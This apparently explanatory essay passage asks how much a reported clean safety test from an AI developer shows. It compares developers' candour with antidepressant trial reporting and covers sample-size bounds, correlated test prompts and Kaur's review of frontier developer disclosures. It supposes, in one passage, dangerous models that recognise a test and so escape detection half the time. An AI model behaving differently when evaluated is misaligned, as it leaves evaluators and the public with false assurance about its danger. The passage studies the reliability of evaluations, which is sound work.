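Suppose again that a test always passes safe models and catches 90% of dangerous ones. Of 100 dangerous models, 10 pass and 90 fail. If developers were as candid as the makers of the older antidepressants, they would report a pass for nearly all of the 10 and for about 27 of the 90, or about 37 in all. They would also report a pass for about 97 of every 100 safe models. A reported pass would therefore be about 2.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (97 to 37). The table's second row is for dangerous models that recognise the test half the time, so it catches only 45% of them.

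| | Fully honest reports | Newer antidepressants' candour | Older antidepressants' candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test catches 90% of dangerous models | 10 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Test catches 45% of dangerous models | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The developer's honesty makes a large difference with the good test but hardly any with the poor one, where even a perfectly honest developer would raise a reader's confidence only from 50% to 65%. Anyone who wants better grounds for trusting these claims should therefore ask how good the test is before asking how honest the company is.

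Developers could measure how often their tests catch a dangerous ability, since Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models known to have one. But developers almost never report this rate, so a reader has to guess which row of the table applies.

A discount based on the drug record may also be too small for AI developers, because the burden of proof runs the other way. A drug company has to show that its drug beats a placebo, which a small or careless trial will often fail to do. An AI developer claiming safety has to show that something harmful didn't happen, which a small or careless test makes easier. Turner's counts include few favorable results that came from weak tests in this way, and they cover only efficacy. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier finding that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely, but that finding doesn't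 show how often a company called a harmful drug safe.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Even an honest test that finds nothing doesn't rule out all danger. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 requests on average, it has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of getting through 520 requests without misbehaving. The table uses Kaur's approach to show how many requests would reduce that chance to 5%.

| True rate of misbehaviour | Chance that 520 requests find nothing | Requests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
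|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

When a test finds no harmful responses in n requests, the true rate is probably below about 3 divided by n. For 520 requests, that is about 0.6%, or one in 174. A developer that reports "no harmful responses" from such a test has therefore shown only that the rate is probably below one in 174. If customers send the model a million requests like those in the test, the result is compatible with more than 5,000 harmful answers.

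A test can provide less evidence than its number of requests suggests, because test requests are often variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others, so the answers aren't independent. If each template has 25 versions and the answers to them have a modest correlation (0.1), 520 requests provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones, by Kaur's approximation. The highest plausible failure rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

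Readers usually can't make this correction because developers don't publish the numbers it requires. Kaur checked nine documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of tries. Even that result, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, was ambiguous. Anthropic found at least one harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The number of harmful responses could have been from four to 20 out of 1,640, a rate of between 0.2% and 1.2% per response.

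Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found them very different. Most people aren't trying to do harm, so the difference isn't surprising, and the comparison can't show how closely the test requests resemble those of real attackers. But if a test samples the wrong requests, adding more of them doesn't limit how far off its result can be.

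Doubts about the developer's honesty matter little when the failure is rare. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, a perfectly reported clean result from 520 requests has a ratio of only 1.3. If the developer is only as candid as the older antidepressant makers were, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and a reader who started out 50% confident in the claim would end at 54%.
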